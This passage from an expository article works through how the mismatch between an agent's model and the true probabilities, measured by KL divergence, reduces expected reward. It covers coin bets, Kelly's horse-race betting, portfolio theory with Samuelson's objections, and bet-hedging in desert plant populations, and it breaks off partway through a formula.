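# How an agent's expected reward depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment

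## What expected reward, a model and a mismatch are

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions and collects a reward that depends on them, such as a gambler, an investor or a program learning to play a game. Its expected reward is the average it would collect if it faced the same situation many times. To choose well, an agent needs a model of what is likely to happen, though it may only act as if it had one rather than hold explicit beliefs. The mismatch is the difference between the model and the true probabilities. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, has a standard measure of its size, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Mismatches of the same size can reduce expected reward by different amounts.

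A bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. Before each toss, an agent can choose either $7 in cash or a ticket that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. Ana puts the probability of heads at 0.9, so she values the ticket at $9, takes it, and earns $9 a toss on average. Ben puts the probability at 0.6, so he values the ticket at $6, takes the cash, and earns $7. Ben's error costs him an average of $2 a toss, and he can't discover it from his own calculations, because by those calculations the cash is the better option.

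The reward an agent loses through an error in its model depends on the error, the payoffs and the way the agent turns probabilities into actions. If Ben had put the probability of heads at 0.75, his model would still have been wrong, but he would have valued the ticket at $7.50, taken it and earned as much as Ana. His original estimate of 0.6 would also have done no harm if the cash offer had been $5. If every payment had been a thousand times larger, the same estimate would have cost him $2,000 a toss.

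### The environment, the model and the goal

Three probability distributions come up repeatedly, and confusion between them causes most of the trouble in this subject.

- **P, the environment distribution**, holds the true probabilities of what will happen. For the coin, P is 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails.
- **Q, the model**, holds the probabilities the agent acts on. Ana's Q equals P. Ben's Q is 0.6 and 0.4.
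- **T, the target distribution**, states a goal. It gives high probability to outcomes the agent prefers, however rare they are. An agent that wants tails might have a T of 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails while knowing perfectly well that heads will usually come up.

Write r(a, x) for the reward when the agent takes action a and outcome x occurs. The expected reward of the action is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,r(a,x).$$

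The agent does not have P, so it picks the action a_Q that makes the same sum largest with Q in place of P. Its expected reward is then the sum of P(x) r(a_Q, x), because the outcomes still follow P. The agent's regret is the amount by which this falls short of the best achievable expected reward. Ben's regret is $2.

If actions influence outcomes, P(x) becomes P(x | a), the probability of x given the action. If the agent acts many times, the single reward becomes a sum. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, usually maximises the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Here r_t is the reward at time t, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The expected value is an average over the histories that P produces when the agent follows its policy, its rule for which action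 to take in each situation. This is true even if the agent worked out that policy using Q.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to it. Surprisal is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The coin calculations below are in bits unless otherwise noted.

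| | Surprisal of heads | Surprisal of tails | Average under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.9 / 0.1) | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| Ben (0.6 / 0.4) | 0.737 | 1.322 | 0.795 |

Ana's average is the entropy of the coin, the average surprisal for an agent whose model is exactly right:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands the same way has an entropy of zero. Ben's average is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal under P for an agent that uses Q. Ben is less surprised than Ana when tails comes up, but tails is too rare to bring his average below hers.

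These quantities can also be read as message lengths. An efficient code gives short strings to common outcomes and long strings to rare ones. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of Morse code, which uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". The ideal length for an outcome, in bits, is its surprisal. Over a long run of tosses, the best code for Ben's model would use an average of 0.795 bits per toss, while the best code for the coin's true probabilities would use 0.469.

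### KL divergence

The KL divergence is the difference between those two averages, the extra surprisal that comes from using Q when P is true:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = 0.795 - 0.469 = 0.326 \text{ bits}.$$

It is never negative. The proof needs one fact about the natural logarithm: ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Put z = Q(x)/P(x) and sum over the outcomes that P makes possible:

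$$-D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right) = \sum_x Q(x) - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The last step is an inequality because Q may put some probability on outcomes that never happen, which the sum leaves out. Both steps are equalities only if Q matches P everywhere. Switching from nats to bits multiplies everything by a positive constant, so the argument still holds. Therefore, no wrong model has a lower average surprisal than the right one, even if its surprisal is lower on particular tosses.

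The order of the two distributions matters, because the first produces the outcomes and the second is the one the agent uses. If the coin really landed heads six times in ten and the agent used 0.9, the extra surprisal would be D(Q||P) = 0.449 bits, not 0.326.

The asymmetry becomes extreme when a model gives zero probability to something that can happen. Suppose an agent is certain that the bent coin always lands heads. Its surprisal at tails is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite, and because tails comes up one time in ten, D(P||Q) is infinite too. If instead the coin always lands heads and the agent gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is only 0.152 bits. No run of heads, however long, could refute this second model, whereas a single tail refutes the first. The agent that is certain of heads would still take the $10 ticket and earn exactly what Ana earns, so the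 infinite divergence doesn't reduce its reward in that decision.

### Mutual information

A better model is one way to be less surprised. Seeing something relevant before the outcome is another, and mutual information measures its value on the same scale. Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws one at random and tosses it. To an agent that does not know which coin it is, the toss is even and has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the coin leaves 0.469 bits. The mutual information between coin and toss is the average reduction:

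$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits},$$

where X is the toss, S is the identity of the coin, and H(X | S) is the average entropy that remains once S is known. The relation runs equally in the other direction: one toss removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was. Mutual information is also a KL divergence in its own right. It is the extra surprisal of an agent that has the right probabilities for the coin and for the toss separately but treats the two as unrelated.

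*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a whole environment instead of a coin. It starts with an observer's uncertainty about the environment and subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns which policy is optimal there.

### The basic identity

Now suppose that an agent's reward on each toss is the logarithm of the probability its model gave to the result. These rewards are never positive, and closer to zero is better. Since log Q(x) equals log P(x) plus log of Q(x)/P(x), the expected reward splits in two:

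$$\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) = -H(P) - D(P\|Q).$$

For Ben, this becomes −0.795 = −0.469 − 0.326. The divergence is the mismatch term, and it is the only part that a better model can remove. Ana has removed all of it and still averages −0.469, because the coin remains unpredictable to anyone who knows only its bias. An observer who could also see how the coin left the hand would do better, but that new information would change the relevant P from toss to toss.

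*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) extends the identity to an agent that both acts and observes. Here P is the environment and Q the agent, the reverse of the paper's notation. Ortega and Braun find that the agent's expected reward, in nats, is the negative of the sum of the entropy of its actions, the entropy of the environment's responses, and the divergence D(P||Q) between the real responses and the predicted ones. Their example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 and an agent that estimates this probability as (n + 1)/(t + 2) after n heads in t tosses. Before the first toss, the estimate is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.368 nats. After ten tosses with nine heads, the estimate is 0.833 and the divergence is 0.018 nats. In their simulated run, the divergence falls to zero and the average surprisal settles at the coin's entropy, 0.325 nats.

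In their second simulation, the entropy term changes as the agents learn, so it can't be treated as a constant. Two agents play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each learns to predict the other's probabilities, so both divergences shrink. But both also drift toward playing at random. The entropy each faces ends at ln 2, the maximum for two outcomes, so neither can predict the other's next move better than chance, even with an accurate model of the other's probabilities.

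Ortega and Braun derive the logarithmic form of reward from three requirements. A reward must be a real number. Rewards must add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee. And a more probable event must always have a higher reward. Only a positive multiple of log-probability satisfies all three. The derivation depends mostly on the third requirement, which is not true of money, since a ticket that pays on tails makes tails the better outcome even if the coin favours heads. The requirement suits a system with no separate payoff, whose preferences an observer infers from what it tends to bring about, but it is a strong assumption to make about rewards in general.

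The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, quoted in *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* (Harré, 2021), wrote that information theory treats the elements of a choice as "absolutely neutral" and interchangeable. Its quantities therefore depend only on how probable the outcomes are. Ben's 0.326 bits are the same whether the ticket pays $10 or $10,000. A divergence can measure lost reward only if the setting ties payoffs to logarithms of probabilities.

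### Error in belief and distance from a goal

Two different divergences appear in this literature, often in near-identical notation. D(P||Q) measures the error in an agent's beliefs, which learning reduces by moving Q toward P. D(P||T) measures how far the world is from what the agent wants, which action reduces by moving P toward T. Ana's model is perfect, so her D(P||Q) is zero. But if she wants tails, with the T of 0.1 and 0.9 above, her D(P||T) is 2.54 bits. Learning can't reduce this, so she would have to bend the coin the other way.

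Wentworth's post is about the second kind. It applies the coding argument to a deliberately "wrong" model that gives short descriptions to desirable states of the world. Under a model that assigns high probability to a house, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description. Wentworth writes M1 for P and M2 for T. A commenter on the post called this "inverse generative modeling", since ordinary modelling adjusts the model to fit the world.

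*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) deliberately merges the two roles. It describes an agent that reduces the divergence of the actual distribution of its inputs and internal variables from a target distribution. The target both expresses the agent's preferences and serves as the model through which it interprets its inputs. The design is coherent, but a small divergence can reflect accurate beliefs, a world arranged to the agent's liking, or some of each. One can infer little from such a formula about how much reward a wrong model loses without knowing which distribution is its second argument.

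### The question in nine settings

- **A gambler at a horse race.** How fast does the gambler's money grow when the gambler's probabilities are wrong, and what part does M, the distribution that the market's odds imply, play in the answer?
- **Organisms in an uncertain climate.** No single seed forecasts the weather, so what counts as the population's Q, and how does a poor one affect its growth?
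- **An engine that draws work from a patterned input.** How much work does it lose if its design fits a different pattern?
- **A forecaster.** Which payments make it best to report one's true probabilities, and what does a bad forecast cost someone who acts on it?
- **A planner with a learned model.** How far can a plan that is optimal in the model fall short in the real environment?
- **A controller that steers toward a goal.** When reward takes the form of a target T, where does an error in Q enter?
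- **An optimal policy.** How much can an observer infer about an environment from the best way of behaving in it?
- **An agent whose reward is successful prediction.** What does it do when it can also choose what it will have to predict?
- **Active inference**, a theory from neuroscience that writes preferences as predictions. Can one still separate a mistaken belief from an unmet goal?

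## A gambler betting on a horse race

When a bettor reinvests all winnings, wealth multiplies from one race to the next, so reward depends on the logarithms of probabilities. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, found this connection while looking for a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between two equally matched teams. The bookmakers haven't heard the results and still offer even money. With a perfect wire, the gambler stakes everything each time and has 2^N times the original capital after N games. With an unreliable wire, staking everything still gives the highest average capital, but the first false report leaves the gambler broke. Kelly worked out how much to stake instead, first for two teams and then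 for any event with a single winner, such as a horse race.

### Why the logarithm adds up

The gambler divides all their wealth among the horses and puts a share Q(x) on horse x. The track pays o(x) dollars for each dollar on the winner, stake included, and nothing on the losers. If horse x wins, the gambler's wealth changes by a factor of Q(x)o(x), and all of it goes on the next race in the same shares. After N races, the wealth is

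$$V_N = V_0\prod_{t=1}^{N} Q(x_t)\,o(x_t).$$

Products are awkward to average, but the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{V_N}{V_0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\big[Q(x_t)\,o(x_t)\big].$$

If the races are independent and follow the same P, the right-hand side converges with probability 1 to the expected value of a single term, by the law of large numbers. That value is the growth rate, G. Logarithms in this section are base 2 except where noted, so a growth rate of 1 bit means that wealth doubles with each race.

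The logarithm appears because the gambler reinvests his winnings, and Kelly wrote that it has "nothing to do with the value function" the gambler attaches to money. He contrasted this case with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should bet the whole dollar on the horse with the highest expected payment, and a divergence no longer measures how much he loses by using a wrong model. The same is true of a trader whose opportunities are too small to absorb more capital.

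### Splitting the growth rate

The growth rate separates into a part that depends on the odds and a part that depends on the bets:

$$G = \sum_x P(x)\log o(x) + \sum_x P(x)\log Q(x).$$

The second sum is the expected log-probability from the basic identity, with betting shares in place of beliefs. It equals −H(P) − D(P||Q), so

$$G = \sum_x P(x)\log o(x) - H(P) - D(P\|Q).$$

The gambler controls only Q, which appears only in the last term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when Q equals P. The best plan is therefore to bet on each horse in proportion to its true chance of winning. Kelly wrote that the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

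The odds still determine how much the gambler makes. If the track keeps nothing for itself, the numbers 1/o(x) add up to 1 and form a probability distribution, M. It represents the market's opinion of the horses. The payoff term is then the average surprisal of someone who uses M, which is H(P) + D(P||M). The entropies cancel, leaving

$$G = D(P\|M) - D(P\|Q).$$

At a track that takes no cut, a gambler who divides money among the horses in proportion to the market's probabilities breaks even whichever horse wins. A gambler can therefore hold money back by betting it this way. To profit in the long run, the gambler needs probabilities that are closer to the true ones than the market's are, as measured by KL divergence. If the market is exactly right, nobody can be closer, so nobody's wealth can grow in the long run.

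Betting here differs from a single choice between a ticket and cash because the size of the bet varies continuously with the estimate, so every error changes it. When the bent coin from earlier is offered at even money, Ana, who knows that heads has a probability of 0.9, grows her wealth at 0.531 bits a toss. Ben, who thinks the probability is 0.6, grows his at 0.205. The gap of 0.326 bits equals Ben's divergence. If Ben had estimated 0.75, he would have lost nothing in the choice between the ticket and $7, but here his wealth would grow 0.105 bits a toss more slowly than Ana's.

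### A race with three horses

*Gambling with Information Theory* (Verkes, 2016) works through a textbook race in which three horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The track pays 3 for 1 on each, so the odds imply that all three are equally likely to win. The payoff term is log 3, or 1.585 bits, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. The difference, 0.085 bits, is the best possible growth rate, equivalent to about 6% a race. The table compares this with three other ways to bet. Its last column assumes that each horse wins exactly as often as its probability implies.

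| Shares on the three horses | D(P\|\|Q), bits | Growth, bits a race | $1,000 after 100 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.085 | about $361,000 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.085 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.25 | −0.165 | about 1 cent |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | minus infinity | $0 |

The third gambler has the wrong favourite and does worse than someone who knows nothing about horses. A gambler with the right favourite can also lose money over time. One who puts 70% on the first horse and splits the rest equally does so, because the divergence is 0.126 bits, more than the market's 0.085. With the remainder split equally, wealth grows only if the share on the favourite is between one third and two thirds. A gambler whose error is moderate still keeps some of the profit. For example, wealth bet 40%, 30% and 30% grows at 0.056 bits per race.

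The last row has the highest expected wealth. Staking everything on the first horse returns an average of $1.50 per dollar, against $1.125 for proportional betting. After ten races, the average is about 58 times the initial stake, but it comes entirely from the one gambler in 1,024 who wins all ten and ends with 59,049 times the stake, while the other 1,023 end with nothing. Being certain of heads didn't hurt Ana's imitator when the only choice was between a ticket and cash, but here a gambler who bets on a model with infinite divergence eventually loses everything.

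### What a tip is worth

The private wire is an example of side information, a signal S that arrives before the bet. The gambler can now choose different shares for each signal, Q(x | s), and the earlier derivation applies to each signal separately. The best shares are P(x | s). The payoff term stays the same, since the bookmakers have not seen the signal, while the entropy term falls from H(X) to H(X | S). The increase in the best growth rate is therefore

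$$\Delta G = H(X) - H(X\mid S) = I(X;S),$$

the mutual information between the signal and the winner.

Suppose an informant at the three-horse race reveals only whether the first horse will win, which is one bit of information. If the answer is yes, the gambler bets everything on the first horse and triples their money. If it is no, they split their money between the other two horses and multiply it by 1.5. The average of log 3 and log 1.5 is 1.085 bits, exactly 1 bit above the previous best. If the informant is right only nine times in ten, the information and the gain both fall to 0.531 bits.

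Only a gambler who knows how reliable the informant is gets the full gain. One who thinks the same informant is right 99 times in 100 loses 0.208 of the 0.531 bits, and one who trusts the informant completely goes broke at the first mistake. The odds don't affect the value of the signal, provided that they don't change in response to it. Kelly showed that the wire is worth its transmission rate even when the odds reflect the wrong probabilities, because the error in the odds adds a separate profit. Earlier results can also serve as a signal. Verkes notes that if the winner depends on past races, the relevant entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the gambler knows those results.

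### When more than one thing pays

Real tracks keep part of the money. If this one pays only 2.7 for 1, staking everything in proportion to P loses 0.067 bits a race. Under Kelly's method for this case, the gambler keeps 79.4% of the money in hand and bets the other 20.6% on the favourite, which gains 0.050 bits a race. Betting in proportion to P is no longer optimal because placing bets that offset each other loses money to the track, and holding cash does not. With other odds, the best plan can include a bet that loses money on average, since it pays when the other bets fail.

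The algebra also doesn't work if the gambler keeps some cash, because wealth after a win is then the sum of the winnings and the cash, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms the way the logarithm of a product does. The same problem arises with shares, because most of them are still worth something at the end of every period. If an investor keeps a fraction Q_i of their wealth in asset i, and the asset multiplies in value by r_i, the growth rate is the expected value of log Σ Q_i r_i.

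Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, tries to recover the three terms with a method the information theorist Thomas Cover used in *Universal Portfolios*. For two assets, a and b, over two periods, the product of two sums becomes a sum of four products:

$$\begin{aligned}&(Q_a r_{a1}+Q_b r_{b1})(Q_a r_{a2}+Q_b r_{b2})\\ &= Q_a^2\,r_{a1}r_{a2}+Q_aQ_b\,r_{a1}r_{b2}+Q_bQ_a\,r_{b1}r_{a2}+Q_b^2\,r_{b1}r_{b2}.\end{aligned}$$

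Each product is the result of holding one asset at a time in a particular order, so it is like a series of horse-race bets. The coefficients add up to 1, so rebalancing a portfolio every period is equivalent to dividing the starting capital once among all possible sequences and never moving money between the parts. This holds exactly for any number of assets and periods.

The next steps are approximations for large n, the number of periods. Stiffelman groups the sequences by how often each asset appears. With natural logarithms, the sequences with frequencies F receive about e^(−nD(F||Q)) of the starting capital, so nearly all of it goes to sequences whose frequencies match the portfolio. Keeping only the sequences that match the growth-optimal portfolio, Q*, Stiffelman obtains

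$$G(Q) = \log \bar R - H(Q^*) - D(Q^*\|Q),$$

where R̄ is a per-period growth factor computed from the combined returns of those sequences. Q* has taken the place of P. In a horse race the two are the same, but in a stock market the best portfolio depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their probabilities.

The formula holds in the limit if the investor already has the best portfolio. For any other portfolio it is only a lower bound, because the approximation discards sequences that start with very little capital, and these can end up with most of the money. For example, suppose an investor can hold cash and a stock that doubles or halves with equal probability. The best portfolio is half of each, which grows at 0.085 bits. A portfolio of only cash has zero growth, but the formula gives minus infinity. With 90% in cash, the growth rate is 0.053 bits below the best, while the divergence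 is 0.737 bits.

An exact inequality does survive, and its proof takes a few lines. Let S* be the growth factor of the best portfolio in one period and S that of any other. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, prove that r_i/S* averages exactly 1 for every asset the best portfolio holds. The quantities Q*_i r_i/S* therefore add up to 1 in every period and average Q*_i over time. Since the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms,

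$$\log\frac{S}{S^*} \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{Q^*_i r_i}{S^*}\,\log\frac{Q_i}{Q^*_i}.$$

Taking expected values gives G(Q*) − G(Q) ≤ D(Q*||Q). In a horse race only one asset pays, so the weighted average has a single term and the two sides are equal. In general, the divergence is only an upper bound on the loss. This also undermines Stiffelman's proposal to read the gap in growth between two strategies, tested on the same historical data, as the difference between their divergences. In the cash example, the gap is 0.085 bits but the difference in divergences is infinite.

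Stiffelman's other proposal is better supported. An investor choosing among start-ups may have no idea how much each will return but some idea which will do best. The "winner fraction" rule divides the money among them in proportion to each one's probability of doing best. Stiffelman proves that the growth rate is then within H(W) of the optimum, where W is the distribution of winners. The argument, which needs no large-n approximation, is that no portfolio can beat one that always holds the winner, and the rule always has a share W_i in whichever asset wins, so its average logarithmic loss is at most the entropy of W.

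The guarantee can be weak, though. With ten equally likely winners, it limits the loss to 3.32 bits a period, which means only that the investor had a tenth of the money on the winner. In the example of cash and a stock, the bound allows a loss of a full bit, although the rule happens to choose the best portfolio.

### Samuelson's objection

Stiffelman calls maximising the expected logarithm of wealth "the objectively optimal way to invest". The economist Paul Samuelson disputed this view for decades. A utility function assigns a value to each level of wealth, and its shape reflects how much risk someone will accept. Samuelson considered logarithmic utility one preference among many and saw no reason why everyone should have it.

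Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, quotes the core of Samuelson's argument. Samuelson accepts as a theorem that, over a long enough period, an investor who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly end up richer than one who follows any other rule. He denies that it follows that this investor must also have the higher expected utility. In the three-horse race, for someone who values each dollar equally, staking everything on the favourite has a higher expected value after one race or a thousand, even though the chance of having anything left shrinks toward zero. A more cautious person would bet less than Kelly recommends. Samuelson conceded the first point in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (1979), writing in words of one syllable that the log bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

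*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation that illustrates the risk of the Kelly strategy. Simulated bettors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 runs, full Kelly betting had a median result of $17,269, but 130 runs ended without a profit and the worst ended with $18. "Half Kelly", which bets half the Kelly amount and keeps the other half in cash, had a median of $8,043, with 46 runs ending without a profit and a worst result of $145. Ziemba defends Kelly betting but accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct.

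In the three-horse race, half Kelly means shares of 5/12, 7/24 and 7/24. The divergence from P is 0.020 bits, which reduces growth from 0.085 to 0.065. A gambler who knows P perfectly can still choose these shares, so the mismatch term measures the growth lost but not whether the cause is a false belief or deliberate caution.

### Cover's reply

Cover and several colleagues answered with theorems about money rather than utility. Kelly had compared the proportional bettor only with gamblers who also bet fixed shares of their money, and the mathematician Leo Breiman soon removed that restriction for repeated, independent investments. In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover (1988) proved that maximising the expected log return at each stage, given the information available, is optimal in the long run however the market behaves.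 This makes the growth result far more general, but Samuelson had already accepted its conclusion.

Bell and Cover's competitive result is a more direct challenge, because it holds even for a single race. Let S* be the log-optimal investor's final wealth and S that of any rival with the same starting capital and information. The expected value of S/S* is at most 1, so after any number of races the rival has at most a one-in-ten chance of having at least ten times as much as the log-optimal investor.

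A rival can beat the log-optimal investor in most single races without contradicting the theorem. Suppose a rival at the three-horse race bets 55% of the stake on the first horse, 45% on the second and nothing on the third. If the first horse wins, the rival ends with 1.65 times the initial stake and the proportional bettor with 1.5 times. If the second wins, they end with 1.35 and 0.75 times the stake, respectively. The rival finishes ahead with probability 3/4 and loses everything with probability 1/4. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the proportional bettor's, S/S*, still averages exactly 1.

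To deal with such rivals, Bell and Cover let both players first make a fair gamble with their starting capital. If the goal is to end with more money than the rival, the right gamble multiplies the starting capital by a random number spread evenly between 0 and 2. A rival whose ratio is R then finishes ahead with probability R/2, or with certainty if R exceeds 2. Since R averages at most 1, the rival's chance of winning is at most one half. Bell and Cover prove that for any contest in which the payoff rises with the ratio of the players' wealth, the optimal strategy is a fair gamble suited to that contest, followed by the same log-optimal portfolio in every case.

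Samuelson also made a narrower complaint, that preferring whichever investment is more likely to come out ahead can lead in circles. Thorp gives an example with three dice, in which Y usually beats X, X usually beats Z, and Z usually beats Y. Bell and Cover answer that ranking portfolios by expected log wealth never produces a circle, and that the portfolio ranked first is also the best by their ratio test.

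These theorems show that the choice of the logarithm isn't arbitrary. Someone who wants the fastest long-run growth, or wants to do well relative to a rival, has a reason to use it even if their own utility isn't logarithmic. But the theorems don't show that everyone should want those things. Samuelson's investor cares about how much money there will be at a fixed date, not about a rival's share or the long-run growth rate, and the competitive theorem doesn't make that irrational. Thorp took this position in 1971, recommending the logarithm to investors who want its properties and conceding that others will find it inappropriate. Cover (2008), in *The Natural Mathematics Arising in Information Theory and Investment*, offered a different defence: "Maybe graceful mathematics is an indication of the right approach." Graceful mathematics is a reason to study the rule, but a weak reason to invest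 one's savings by it.

### Does Kelly betting presuppose logarithmic utility?

The same argument came up in an online forum discussion of *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a post that draws on the physicist Ole Peters's ideas. In the post, Alice and Bob each take $100 to a casino where double-or-nothing bets win 60% of the time. Alice can buy a hundred separate $1 tickets, so she will probably leave the first round with about $120. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price he likes. If he always stakes everything, he has about a 0.6% chance of still having money after ten rounds. If he stakes 20% of his money each time, it grows by about 2% a round in the long run. On this view, Bob should maximise his growth over time instead of an average over outcomes he will never experience, and the logarithm is only a convenient way to calculate this.

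A commenter replied that if Bob really wants the highest expected amount of money, he should bet everything every time. Over 100 rounds he would almost certainly go broke, but by his own standards he would have no reason to regret it, because the tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweighs everything else. The commenter argued that if this seems absurd, it is because nobody values money that way. Another participant, who had sided with Kelly, came to agree that much of the trouble lay in imagining a game that Bob never leaves, in which a Kelly bettor wouldn't get to spend his winnings either.

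The commenter is right about what Bob should do if he has a fixed number of rounds and a fixed utility function. Peters's own paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, describes the time-average calculation as mathematically equivalent to Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility of 1738, so changing the justification doesn't change the rule. But the growth formula needs no utility function. It describes what happens to reinvested money, whether or not its owner cares about growth. A preference is involved only when someone treats the growth rate as the reward to maximise.

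How much this matters depends on how long the game lasts. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* presents theory and evidence that the "long run" can be very long when the investments are risky. In the forum discussion, the post's author pointed to an exact solution of a finite game much like Bob's, found by working backward from the last round, and thought it was roughly Kelly betting. The person who had computed the solution disagreed, because even 300 rounds were too few for the two to converge, and the Kelly rule made substantially less money than the exact optimum.

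## Organisms that hedge against an uncertain season

Desert annual plants get one chance to reproduce. A seed that germinates in a wet year leaves many offspring, but one that germinates in a drought usually leaves none. In many of these species, some seeds germinate each year and the rest stay dormant in the soil. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means that a lineage spreads its members across several types so that no single season can wipe it out.

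Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, show that the growth of such a lineage can follow the same formula as the wealth of Kelly's gambler, with shares of seeds replacing shares of money. The model Q is implicit in the proportions of each type rather than held by any individual seed. Natural selection adjusts those proportions, because lineages with better ones leave more descendants. The types need not differ in their genes. Kardar (2007), commenting on research into bacteria, explains that cells with identical genes can form distinct groups because some genes are on in one group and off in the other, and that their descendants can inherit these settings.

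Logarithms in this section are base 2, including in results that some of the sources state in nats.

### One season for the whole population

*On the fitness of informative cues in complex environments* (Mafessoni, Lachmann and Gokhale, 2021) uses an invented example in which a germinating seed leaves 5 seeds in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while a dormant seed counts as 2 in either. A real dormant seed can't double, but the best mix of germinating and dormant seeds depends only on the ratios between their yields. If wet and dry years are equally likely, three lineages compare as follows.

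| | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All germinate | × 5 | × 1 | × 3 | × 2.24 |
| All stay dormant | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Two thirds germinate | × 4 | × 1.33 | × 2.67 | × 2.31 |

The mixed lineage has a lower average yearly growth factor than the one that always germinates, but it grows faster over the long run. After ten wet and ten dry years, it has almost twice as many seeds. As with the gambler, this is because growth multiplies from year to year, so the long-run rate is the expected logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

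This depends on all the seeds having the same weather. If each seed's weather were independent, half of a large population would have a wet year every year. The population would then grow by the ordinary average, and the lineage that always germinates would grow fastest.

Samuelson asked why an investor should want to maximise expected log wealth. For a lineage, the case for the logarithm doesn't depend on preferences. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, point out that the strategy with the highest expected log growth almost surely comes to dominate in the long run, although another may do better over a short period, such as a single generation. The calculation also treats the population as infinitely divisible, so it ignores the risk that a small population will die out in a run of bad years.

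### Types that survive only in their own season

The exact formula needs a harsher world. Imagine two specialists, one that leaves 8 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year, and another that leaves 8/3 seeds in a dry year and none in a wet year. Write d(x) for the number of seeds left by the type suited to season x, and Q(x) for that type's share of the population. The population multiplies by Q(x)d(x), just as the gambler's wealth multiplies by the share on the winner times the odds, so

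$$G = \sum_x P(x)\log d(x) - H(P) - D(P\|Q).$$

With wet and dry years equally likely, the payoff term is 2.208 bits and the entropy is 1 bit.

| Share of wet specialists | Wet year | Dry year | D(P\|\|Q), bits | Growth, bits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 4 | × 1.33 | 0 | 1.208 |
| 90% | × 7.2 | × 0.27 | 0.737 | 0.471 |
| 100% | × 8 | × 0 | infinite | minus infinity |

The population with 90% wet specialists has a higher average than the evenly split one (3.73 against 2.67), but after five wet and five dry years, the evenly split population is 165 times as large. *Redefining Fitness* (2025), which derives the same three terms, notes that even a perfectly matched population grows only if its payoff term exceeds the entropy of its environment.

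The payoffs play the part of a track's odds. A population with one quarter wet specialists and three quarters dry specialists doubles every year whatever the weather, so these shares correspond to M, and

$$G = \log 2 + D(P\|M) - D(P\|Q).$$

*Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate* (2013) gives a decomposition of this kind for cells. Here M is the worst possible distribution of environments, and the first term is the growth rate a population can still achieve under it. Unlike a gambler at a track that takes no cut, a lineage can therefore grow without knowing more than anyone else. But to outgrow a rival with the same types, its divergence must be smaller than the rival's.

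Competition between such lineages follows the same mathematics as learning. After each season, every lineage's size is multiplied by a factor proportional to the share Q(x) it had given to that season, because d(x) is the same for all lineages. Rescaling the sizes to add up to 1 gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, with lineages in place of hypotheses.

### Types that do partly well in both seasons

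Real seeds aren't so specialised, but Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues found a way to keep the formula. They treat each real type as a mixture of imaginary specialists. In the example of Mafessoni and colleagues, a germinating seed does exactly as well in each season as a batch made up of 5/8 wet specialists and 3/8 dry ones, since 8 × 5/8 = 5 and 8/3 × 3/8 = 1. A dormant seed is equivalent to 1/4 and 3/4. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, the population therefore acts on the model

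$$Q(\text{wet}) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac38\,g,$$

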